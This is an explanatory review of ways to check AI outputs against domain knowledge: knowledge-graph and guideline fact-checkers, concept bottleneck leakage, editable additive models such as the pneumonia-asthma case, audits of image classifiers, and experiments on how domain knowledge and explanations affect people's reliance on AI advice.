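TripleCheck gets triples from a language model and from a separate program that recognises biomedical names and relations. It merges the two lists, spells out abbreviations and links each name to its entry in the graph. Language models seem well suited to extracting claims. In tests of a similar checker, *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) found that they did this better than QuickUMLS, an older tool that looks up medical terms.

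TripleCheck then extracts triples from the retrieved documents and looks for a match. If it finds the same triple, the documents support the claim. If not, a language model judges whether the documents imply the claim, contradict it or do neither. A paper reporting that homocysteine rose in patients with low B12 could therefore support the first triple without using the same words.

At the same time, TripleCheck looks for each triple in a large biomedical knowledge graph, which draws on research papers, clinical trials and patents. If neither the triple nor a close variant is there, TripleCheck fetches documents that mention both of its terms and has the language model judge those too. The two searches produce four verdicts:

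| In the retrieved text? | In the graph? | Verdict | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fully supported | The claim is established and the answer's sources support it |
| No | Yes | Supported by the graph only | The claim may well be true, but the answer's sources don't show it |
| Yes | No | Supported by the retrieved text only | The claim is new, or the graph has a gap |
| No | No | Unsupported | The model may have invented the claim |

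TripleCheck displays the evidence but never changes the answer. One flag warns the user if the retrieved text contradicts the claim, and another warns them if the graph does.

González and colleagues tested the tool on SciFact, a benchmark that pairs scientific claims with research abstracts. SciFact labels the B12 claim as unsupported because the paired abstract doesn't establish it, but the graph contains good evidence for the claim. About 10% of the claims that SciFact labels as unsupported or contradicted fell into this "graph only" group. Someone who checked only the cited source might reject these claims, which would be underreliance if they are true. The "graph only" verdict signals that she should look for a better source before rejecting them.

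TripleCheck scored an F1 of 0.70 on SciFact without training on the benchmark. Another method reached 0.79 under similar conditions, so TripleCheck's main attraction is the detail it gives rather than its accuracy. The evidence from users is preliminary. One biomedical researcher reviewed 30 examples and said the breakdown helped in deciding which parts of an answer to trust, but nobody measured whether those decisions were right.

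The researcher also treated the graph as more trustworthy than the retrieved text. This may overrate the graph, because software built it by extracting relations from documents. An entry shows only that some document appears to state the relation, which may still be false. A triple can also be weaker than the claim it was extracted from. In one of González and colleagues' examples, a statement that the gene DMRT1 determines sex becomes (DMRT1, associated with, sex determination). A match would confirm the association but leave the stronger statement unchecked.

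A fact can also be missing from a graph because it is recent, concerns a rare disease or was simply never added. Farrugia and Dingli checked their 50 medical claims against a small graph of 98 facts, using correct formulas so that bad translations wouldn't affect the result. The system verified 30 claims, rejected one and marked 19 as indeterminate. The indeterminate claims included all 12 conditional ones, which state that something holds, or doesn't hold, under a given condition. One indeterminate claim was that patients with kidney failure should not receive drugs that damage the kidneys. If an interface showed "not found" and "contradicted" in the same red, users might reject sound safety advice.

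### Checking an answer against guidelines

Guidelines contain qualifications that a triple leaves out, so other systems check claims directly against the guideline text. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) describes one for questions about cancer treatment. A language model answers a question from guideline passages and splits its answer into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that can be checked by themselves, typically about seven per answer. For each claim, the system retrieves fresh passages, and the model marks the claim true or false. It rewrites the false claims, checks them again up to three times, and then revises the answer.

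One system lets the user trace each claim to a guideline passage. In a test, its first choice of passage was correct 75% of the time, and the correct passage was among its top three 92% of the time.

In a conference abstract on the same algorithm, Domres, Vladika and colleagues, in *Development and Validation of a Fact-Checking Algorithm to Enhance the Explainability*, report that it detected 50% of hallucinations (false statements that contradict established knowledge) and 58% of inaccuracies. Those rates come from prostate cancer questions that the researchers also used to choose the prompts. The full paper shows lower rates on other questions:

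| Questions | Hallucinations detected | Inaccuracies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Used to choose the prompts | 50% | 58% |
| Separate test set | 38% | 50% |
| Real cases from tumour boards, where specialists plan treatment | 25% | 24% |

Only 1% or 2% of the claims were hallucinations, so those rates are based on few errors. The algorithm missed many errors, but 100% and 97% of the claims it flagged in the two new sets were wrong. The revised answer was better than the original in 12% of test questions and worse in 0%. In tumour board cases, it was better in 40% and worse in 6%. A trial with clinicians has separately examined whether such evidence helps doctors judge answers.

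While tuning the prompts, the researchers found that catching more errors meant raising more false alarms. Without worked examples in the prompt, the checker found 44% of the false claims, and 95% of its flags were right. With four examples, it found 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right. They chose the four-example prompt because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss the false alarms.

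An audit in cardiology suggests that this is risky. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, ran a similar check-and-rewrite system on 160 questions, several times each. They then examined all 606 flags from the first round of checking:

| What was behind the flag | Flags |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
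| The claim agreed with the guidelines, and the checker was mistaken | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to a source outside the database | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of a guideline | 37 |

A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Her results imply that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. Together, the figures suggest that the checker flagged roughly 40% of wrong claims and 2% of right ones, which made a wrong claim about 20 times as likely to be flagged as a right one. But right claims outnumbered wrong ones by about 19 to 1, so a flagged claim was about as likely to be right as wrong. These estimates are loose because the doctor found only five errors, but a flag from this system is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it.

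The system rewrote the flagged claims anyway, which made some correct claims wrong. Rewriting caused 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker was still flagging in the final answers. Masimov and colleagues report that such errors remained in only 1.7% of final answers. That figure excludes errors that the checker accepted, and the doctor's review implies about 450 of those across the 1,920 answers. TripleCheck avoids introducing errors through rewriting because it shows the evidence and leaves the answer unchanged.

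Three checking runs together caught 71% to 80% of the errors that the audit confirmed, compared with 36% to 41% for a single run. Checking with a second, stronger model also helped. Three of the 11 accepted claims that it disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 that it didn't dispute.

The 37 claims that followed a different version of a guideline show that knowledge can go out of date. A check can show that the model's output differs from the database, but not which is current. If a hospital's database is older than the model's training data, the same rewriting step could replace current advice with outdated advice.

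Farrugia and Dingli score each source by averaging five numbers between 0 and 1, which measure its digital signature, reputation, freshness, completeness of records and agreement with other sources. Their system marks a claim as verified if the best supporting source scores above 0.5 and more than 0.3 higher than the best contradicting source.

In the paper's example, a World Health Organization entry on aspirin scores 0.765. If its freshness fell to zero, it would still score about 0.6 and pass. Freshness can add at most 0.2 to a score, so a new guideline can't overrule an old one that is otherwise equal. If the graph contained both guidelines, the system would label the claim indeterminate, which is safe but leaves the user to find out which guideline is current. If it contained only the old one, the system would keep verifying outdated advice.

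### What gets lost when an answer is split

Suppose an AI system answers that trimethoprim is unsuitable for a patient because she has arthritis. A checker that splits the answer into atomic claims would pass both "trimethoprim is unsuitable for her" and "she has arthritis", since both are true. But the reason given is wrong. Trimethoprim is unsuitable because she takes methotrexate. A doctor who believed the answer might withhold trimethoprim from other people with arthritis and prescribe it to someone who takes methotrexate for psoriasis.

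*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking *snippets* instead of atomic claims. A snippet is a group of clauses that only make sense together, such as a conclusion and its reason, or a test result and its normal range. The researchers regrouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 snippets. With the strongest checker, the F1 score for finding false statements rose from 0.321 with atomic claims to 0.431 with snippets. Among the patterns that join several claims, the gain was largest for chains of causes and conditions, such as "A because B".

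The benefit disappeared on a dataset made up almost entirely of single sentences, which leave little to regroup. When software rather than people formed the snippets, most of the weaker checkers did worse with snippets than with atomic claims. The best score was only 0.431, so checkers still miss many false statements or flag many true ones.

Iqbal and colleagues also labelled each snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient in the question. The two labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%). The trimethoprim recommendation was wrong for the patient in question, but trimethoprim does generally treat urinary tract infections, and any guideline check would confirm that. Masimov and colleagues' system doesn't check statements about the individual patient, because a general guideline can't confirm them. A doctor who sees a tick beside every claim still has to judge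 whether the advice suits the patient.

### Named concepts

The components described so far work on statements, but many medical models take an image and produce a label or a score. A *concept bottleneck model* makes such a prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts that people have named, and then predicts the answer from those estimates:

input → concepts → prediction

For example, a model might estimate from a knee X-ray whether there are bone spurs and whether the joint space has narrowed, and use those estimates to predict how severe the patient's arthritis is. Suppose it gives bone spurs a value of 0.9, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. A radiologist sees no spurs on the X-ray and changes the value to 0. The model then recalculates the severity from the corrected value, without retraining. Researchers call such a correction an *intervention*.

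This lets the radiologist use her knowledge to check each concept against the image and to judge whether those concepts justify the prediction. Both checks rely on the prediction depending only on what the concepts mean.

The main objection to models that score named concepts and then predict from those scores is that the scores often carry other information, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose that a model scores X-rays for bone spurs, and that most severe cases in its training data came from one hospital, whose X-rays carry a distinctive mark. The model could learn to give bone spurs a score of 0.92 when it detects the mark and 0.88 when it doesn't. A radiologist would take both scores to mean that spurs are present, but the model's second step can use the difference to predict severity.

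A telltale sign of leakage is a model that does too well. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true concept values:

Leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy at best and the model reaches 86%, the other six points must come from somewhere else. A score of zero doesn't rule out leakage, though, because a model that reaches only 75% may also be using hidden information.

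Leakage can also cause a user's correction to make the prediction worse. If the radiologist changes 0.92 to 1, she makes the concept more accurate but erases the hidden signal that the second step was using. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, rounding each concept to yes or no before the second step. In the example, 0.92 and 0.88 would both become "yes".

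Another proposed remedy, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), is to add extra concepts that the model learns for itself. The idea is that the named concepts are too few to hold everything useful in an image, so the model encodes the rest inside them. Adding concepts may reduce this leakage, but the extra ones have no names, so a user can't check them against what she knows.

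How much a model leaks depends on its design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage. The first scrambles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the model uses their meaning. The second replaces the model's own estimates of the concepts with the correct values and checks whether accuracy holds up. The proposed design showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier one leaked strongly.

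Some models also have a route from the input to the prediction that bypasses the concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats as another source of leakage. Standard measures can miss it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on how much more the estimated concepts revealed about the answer than the true concepts did. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth got the best score, almost zero, only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A radiologist could find every concept it displayed correct and still not know why it made its prediction.

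## How do experts inspect a model for behaviour that contradicts what is known?

Experts work out which patterns a model has learned and look for any that contradict what is known about the subject. They can find faults this way that a doctor checking outputs one at a time may take months to notice, such as errors that affect a whole group of patients. The results can show which cases to trust the model on, and sometimes let the developers repair it before anyone uses it.

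### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a large research project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

The most accurate models were neural networks, whose many layers of calculation people can't easily read. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

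The researchers also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

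The neural networks had learned from similar records, so they had surely picked up the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which gives asthma a single weight that they can find and change.

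An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well, and correcting it would have lowered its score. Someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see that the pattern would not hold once the model was used to decide who got treatment.

### How an additive model makes its rules visible

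Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a *generalized additive model*. Such a model computes a separate score for each feature of a patient and adds them up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each *f* is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into a score, which raises the predicted risk if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. Caruana and colleagues' version also had ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and software can draw these terms as heat maps. The model uses nothing else to make its prediction, so an expert who has looked at every graph has seen the whole model.

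The asthma graph showed the old pattern again. An expert can repair it by deleting the term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Take an 86-year-old with asthma and a fever above 41.5°C, and suppose that all other terms are zero. The asthma scores below are invented, and the others are close to those in the real model:

| | As learned | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
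| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Fever | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total | −1.15 | −0.85 | −0.55 |
| Predicted risk of death | 24% | 30% | 37% |

The graphs also showed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because patients with these conditions also got earlier or more intensive care. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that the dataset contained no values in that range because whoever recorded the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

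The additive model is much easier to read than a random forest, and it was no less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. But Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causes. If developers remove a feature and retrain the model, the curves for related features change. If they deleted asthma, for instance, wheezing might take over part of its effect.

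Large models are also harder to inspect. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which a doctor can read in an afternoon. A second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues examined only the terms that contributed most to its predictions for three patients.

Even a single graph can be hard to judge. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the graphs for pairs of features are often too irregular for anyone to compare meaningfully with domain knowledge. His alternative restricts each of these graphs to a single smooth hill. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. Language models might also help people read such graphs. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did reasonably well at this, but advises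 people to treat its answers as suggestions.

### Editing the curves

Changing an additive model used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that displays each of the model's curves and lets an expert reshape it with a mouse. The expert can drag part of a curve up or down, flatten it, draw a straight line between two points, or make it rise steadily. In the last case, the software finds the rising curve closest to the original.

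A physician on the team used it on a model trained on the records of 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He made three changes to the temperature curve:

- The risk peaked at about 96°F (35.6°C). There is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be in more danger than one at 95°F, so he replaced the peak with a straight line.
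- The risk dipped between 103°F and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, which delayed sepsis treatment until after the period the model covered. He flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were.
- The risk wobbled between 104°F and 105.5°F. He made it rise steadily, so that no child would miss out on care by falling into a dip.

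GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, for all patients or for a subgroup such as girls. It also shows which other features the affected patients share, keeps a history of changes, and requires the expert to confirm every edit before saving. These safeguards can help experts notice when an edit has made predictions worse for some group, but not whether the edit was medically right, because the records used for checking reflect the same treatment habits as the training data.

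Developers can also impose what they know during training. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) describes an additive model that can force a curve to be smooth or to move in only one direction. The version that beat other additive models on several real datasets had no such constraints, so that result doesn't show how much the constraints reduce accuracy.

### Inspecting models that read images

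Experts cannot look up a curve for asthma or age in a model that takes an image. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes research from 2020 on models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many developers took COVID-positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

DeGrave and his colleagues trained models in the same way. The AUC was 0.99 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from other hospitals. They then made *saliency maps*, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, neither of which radiologists use to diagnose COVID-19. Earlier developers had published only one to three saliency maps each,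 which was too few to reveal the problem.

Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave mentions models for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Other hospitals use drains too, so such a model could do well there and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

A saliency map shows where the important part of an image is, but not what about it matters. It is of little use if a model responds to the colour of the whole photograph. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, developed a more informative method and applied it to five systems that classify skin lesions, including two smartphone apps:

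1. For each classifier, they trained a second model to alter photographs. From one photograph it produces two realistic versions, one that the classifier rates as benign and one that it rates as malignant.
2. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs without knowing which version was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, and described every difference they could see.
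3. The researchers counted how often each attribute differed, and in which direction, and compared this with how dermatologists use that attribute.

They found that many of the cues the classifiers used were medically sound. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference, and it nearly always pushed the output towards melanoma, as it should. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours in the lesion and to irregular pigment networks. But the classifiers also used the skin around the lesion, including its texture, hair, brown spots and pinkness.

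The two versions of a photograph can differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one attribute. But software can change colour alone, so the researchers tested its effect by making 20,260 images pinker. One classifier's output moved towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the altered pairs had suggested. A change of lighting or camera could therefore change the result.

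Some other attributes were harder to interpret. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou offers a less favourable explanation for hair, which is that a classifier's training data may have happened to include many melanomas on hairy skin. Darker surrounding skin pushed outputs towards malignant, but the altered images couldn't show whether skin tone or lighting was responsible.

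Much of the X-ray models' apparent accuracy came from shortcuts, which is a good reason not to use the models at all. The skin classifiers relied on both sound signs and doubtful ones, so the audit is more useful for identifying risky cases, such as photographs in unusual light. Agreement with dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy, since the classifier that best matched their judgements of the altered pairs was not the most accurate.

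Newer image generators may make such audits easier. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, from 2025, describes one that adds or removes signs of disease in images of the retina. Experts couldn't tell its colour photographs from real ones, but they could identify its cross-sectional scans more often than expected by chance.

### False cues that nobody suspects

Explanations may work well in published examples because the researchers already know what is wrong with the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting false cues. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave every image in one category a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other categories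 switched its prediction to the marked category more than 85% of the time.

Feature-based explanations highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it, but they also tended to highlight it for models that didn't use it. They were poor at revealing the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. When an image didn't contain the cue, there was nothing suspicious to highlight.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some people received a warning about possible false cues. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

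| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature-based explanations | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw explanations without a warning hesitated over the faulty model but did not reject it. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how strongly a model's predictions depend on a concept that someone has chosen to test, so the method worked only if someone had already thought of the cue. An inspector with domain knowledge knows that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone age, but she may not think to ask about tags.

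*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. The objection is also weaker against other forms of inspection. An expert can notice the graph for asthma in an additive model without already suspecting a problem with asthma, as long as it is a recorded feature. In the skin audit, the dermatologists had no list of attributes to look for, but they found several that nobody had reported before. DeGrave and colleagues accept that they could have missed cues that rarely appear in the images or that people can't see or describe.

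### Questions with known answers

Scholars can look for faults in a language model by asking it questions they can already answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a model about papers the scientists had written. The model answered using passages retrieved from those papers. The team used 68 answers to draw up a list of 20 kinds of error in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, poor formatting and system failures.

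Some of the errors would have fooled most readers. Asked what a diffractive optic is, the model gave a fluent answer about reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. A specialist pointed out that these devices work by diffraction, as their name suggests. When asked how people make them, the model described their properties and uses instead. Checking the statements one by one would not have revealed the problem, since nearly all of them were true.

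Ten more scientists then tested the list. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers and first criticised the model's answers without a checklist. All ten noticed that the model had misinterpreted a paper, but only one reported made-up citation details. They then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the list of errors, and eight found such details. Like the people in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, they were better at finding a fault when prompted to look for it.

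Some of that improvement may have come from looking twice, because no group took a second look without the checklist. The scientists also found the checklist tiring. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest having software check the citations so that experts can concentrate on errors that take knowledge of the field to spot.

The model was Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that was already old by 2026, so a newer one may make different mistakes. The questioning method would still work, and it can show which kinds of question need the most care. For example, when the scientists asked how someone had carried out a study, 44% of the errors were omissions, though this doesn't show how often such answers were wrong. A model that does well on a scientist's own papers may do worse on papers outside her field, where she is less able to check it.

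### When the surprising pattern is true

An expert can also mistakenly change a model that was right. Caruana and colleagues noticed that the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Nothing in the body changes suddenly at 67, but many patients in the 1990s had retired at about 65, which may have affected their insurance and how soon they saw a doctor. The jump at 86 was harder to explain. Doctors may have treated people over 85 differently, or the jump may have been chance variation in the sample.

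Caruana and colleagues left the question open and suggested training the model on other samples to see whether the later jump persisted. When Wang and colleagues demonstrated GAM Changer on a pneumonia model, however, the user smoothed the curve between ages 81 and 87 to match the clinical view that risk rises gradually. If risk really does jump within that range, the smooth curve will overstate it just below the jump and understate it just above.

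Experts' categories can also discard useful information. In the original pneumonia project, doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. Models may also find signs in images that no expert knows about. DeGrave notes that AI can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult, and that unexpected behaviour might lead to new ways of detecting disease.

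The physician who edited the sepsis model defended his changes as safer: "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." Missing a child with sepsis is worse than examining a healthy one, but raising a predicted risk can also harm patients. Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are dangerous, especially for people with weak immune systems, and that low-risk pneumonia patients are safer at home.

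The case for changing the asthma term was strong because doctors could explain why the data showed the pattern and why relying on it would harm patients. Nobody has given a comparable explanation for the jump at 86. Until someone does, an expert has better reason to check whether the jump appears in new data than to change the curve.

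## What happens when people without expertise are given domain knowledge?

Most people who take advice from an AI system know far less about the subject than the doctors and scientists who inspect models. Designers could try to make up for this by showing expert knowledge next to the system's advice. Dikmen and Burns (2022) tested this idea in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance*, using peer-to-peer lending, in which private investors lend to strangers through a website and lose money if the borrower stops paying.

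Participants without expertise in lending chose investments in a simulator with help from an AI assistant. Some also had access to knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified. For example, an investor might learn from an ordinary explanation that a borrower's debts counted against a loan, and from domain knowledge how large debts can be, relative to income, before lenders worry.

People given domain knowledge relied less on the AI assistant when it was wrong, and they reported trusting it less. But their overall investment performance was no better than that of people without the knowledge.

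Dikmen's University of Waterloo thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment of this kind with 60 participants. One group saw the domain knowledge on a separate display, another saw it inside the AI assistant, and a third did not see it. Both the thesis and the article report that people with the knowledge relied less on the AI when it was wrong. Unlike the article, the thesis reports better task performance and only a limited effect on what people thought of the AI.

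The two accounts may use different measures of performance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 20 people, so returns would also depend heavily on a few loans that happened to go bad. The lower reliance on wrong advice is therefore the firmer result, and it is uncertain whether the knowledge made anyone a better investor.

### Calibration or general caution?

Relying less on wrong advice looks like better calibration, but people who had simply become warier of all advice would do the same. Suppose that an assistant gives 100 recommendations, each either to make a loan or to refuse it, and that 70 are right. Here are four invented groups of investors:

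| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domain knowledge | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 62 |
| Uses the knowledge to spot errors | 56 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 68 |
| Becomes warier of all advice | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 54 |
| Some of both | 50 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 62 |

The last three groups all follow wrong advice less often than the first, and by the same amount, so an experimenter who looked only at responses to wrong advice couldn't tell these three groups apart.

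The bottom row matches the article most closely. These investors have learned something, since they follow 71% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while the first group follows 80% of each. But right advice is more common, so a small drop in how often they follow it cancels a larger improvement on wrong advice. Unchanged performance is therefore compatible with some gain in calibration. If the thesis is right that performance improved, the second row may be nearer the truth. To decide between the two rows, one would need to know how often people with the knowledge followed the assistant when it was right.

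A cautious investor might earn more despite making fewer good decisions, because a bad loan can lose the whole sum, while refusing a good one gives up only the interest.

Domain knowledge may make people more cautious about AI predictions in general, as other kinds of extra information have. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), some participants saw their peers' second opinions alongside an AI model's prediction. The peers agreed with the model on 77%, 51% or 30% of tasks, depending on the group. All three groups relied on the model less than people who saw no second opinions, whether the model was right or wrong.

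Domain knowledge might have a similar effect just by giving people something else to think about. An experiment could test this by giving one group a display of the same size with no useful information on it. None of the three groups in Dikmen's thesis received such a display.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Researchers can also compare subjects people know something about with subjects they don't. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) used two prediction tasks. In one, people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, which most people have some ideas about. In the other, they predicted what kind of trees covered a piece of land, which few people know how to do.

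Wang and Yin tested four common types of explanation in randomised experiments. Feature-based explanations led to more appropriate reliance in a task about reoffending, but not in one about forests, where few people know whether a hillside's altitude makes spruce more likely. This fits the argument of Chen, Feng and colleagues that people need some knowledge of the subject to judge an explanation.

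Explanations don't always help, even when people know something about the subject. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran the law school experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, along with experiments on two other datasets. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations only made them more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

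Becoming more willing to accept advice, like becoming generally more cautious, does not necessarily make a user better at telling right advice from wrong. Greater willingness raises RAIR and lowers RSR, the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues use.

### Easy and hard decisions

Wang and Yin's two tasks differed in more than how much people knew. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) point out in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that a task can be easy or hard regardless of people's knowledge of the subject. In their experiment, they kept the subject the same and varied the difficulty of the decisions.

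Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI model's prediction appeared above the text. About half of the participants also saw a feature-based explanation, shown as highlighted words.

To measure overreliance, Zhang and colleagues needed cases where the AI was wrong and people would not have made the same mistake by themselves. They chose these cases in three steps:

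1. They picked 30 biographies that the model had misclassified.
2. They asked 12 volunteers to classify them without AI, and dropped the 11 for which the most common answer was the same as the AI's.
3. From the remaining 19, they chose 14 that covered a wide range of difficulty.

Each of the 200 participants in the main experiment first classified nine of these 14 biographies without AI. They then judged the other five, mixed in with 14 biographies that the AI had classified correctly, and saw the AI's prediction for each one. The AI was right about 74% of these 19 biographies. Participants did not know this figure, and nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

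The answers from the first part supplied the difficulty scores. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a decision is hard if people disagree about it, so they calculated

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

where *a* is the share of participants who chose the most popular answer. With five professions, *a* can't be lower than 0.2. If everyone chooses the same profession, *d* is 0, and if the answers are spread evenly, *d* is 1. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.1, where about 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

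The score measures how hard it is to choose between answers, regardless of which is correct, so a biography that led nearly everyone to the same wrong answer would count as easy.

People accepted wrong predictions much more often on the harder biographies. On the easy ones, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights seemed to make overreliance slightly worse. Based on the fitted odds, this reversal happened at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people working alone agree on an answer.

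A highlight might help with an easy case. Suppose the AI answers "surgeon" and highlights the word "surgery", but the biography describes someone who lectures on the history of surgery. A reader who can see that the person is a professor will also see from the highlight where the AI went wrong. In a harder case, where the biography could fit either a professor or a psychologist, the highlighted words may suit both.

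The statistical evidence for the pattern is modest. The interaction between explanations and difficulty had a *p*-value of 0.039 for accepting wrong predictions and 0.118 for choosing the correct profession, and chance could easily produce the second result. Highlights also didn't remove the harm from wrong predictions. People with AI were less accurate on these 14 biographies than people without it at every level of difficulty, even when they saw explanations.

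Zhang and colleagues analysed only the cases that the AI got wrong, so their results don't show whether highlights also made people reject correct predictions. But general caution is a less likely explanation here than in the lending experiment. If highlights had made people warier of the AI as a whole, they should also have reduced acceptance of its predictions on hard biographies.

Participants seem to have been largely unaware of these influences. Ninety-one of them answered optional questions about how much they had thought about the AI's prediction, and their ratings differed little between easy and hard biographies or between the two groups. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), by contrast, people who knew less about investing felt more influenced by an AI adviser, but the differences in their behavior were not statistically significant.

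### Hard to solve, but easy to check

A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues seems to contradict these results. It found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI in harder tasks, which were more complex mazes.

"Hard" means different things in the two experiments. A complex maze takes a lot of effort, but anyone who puts in enough will find a clear solution. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, and rereading it may not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues call this second kind of difficulty *decision difficulty* to distinguish it from complexity.

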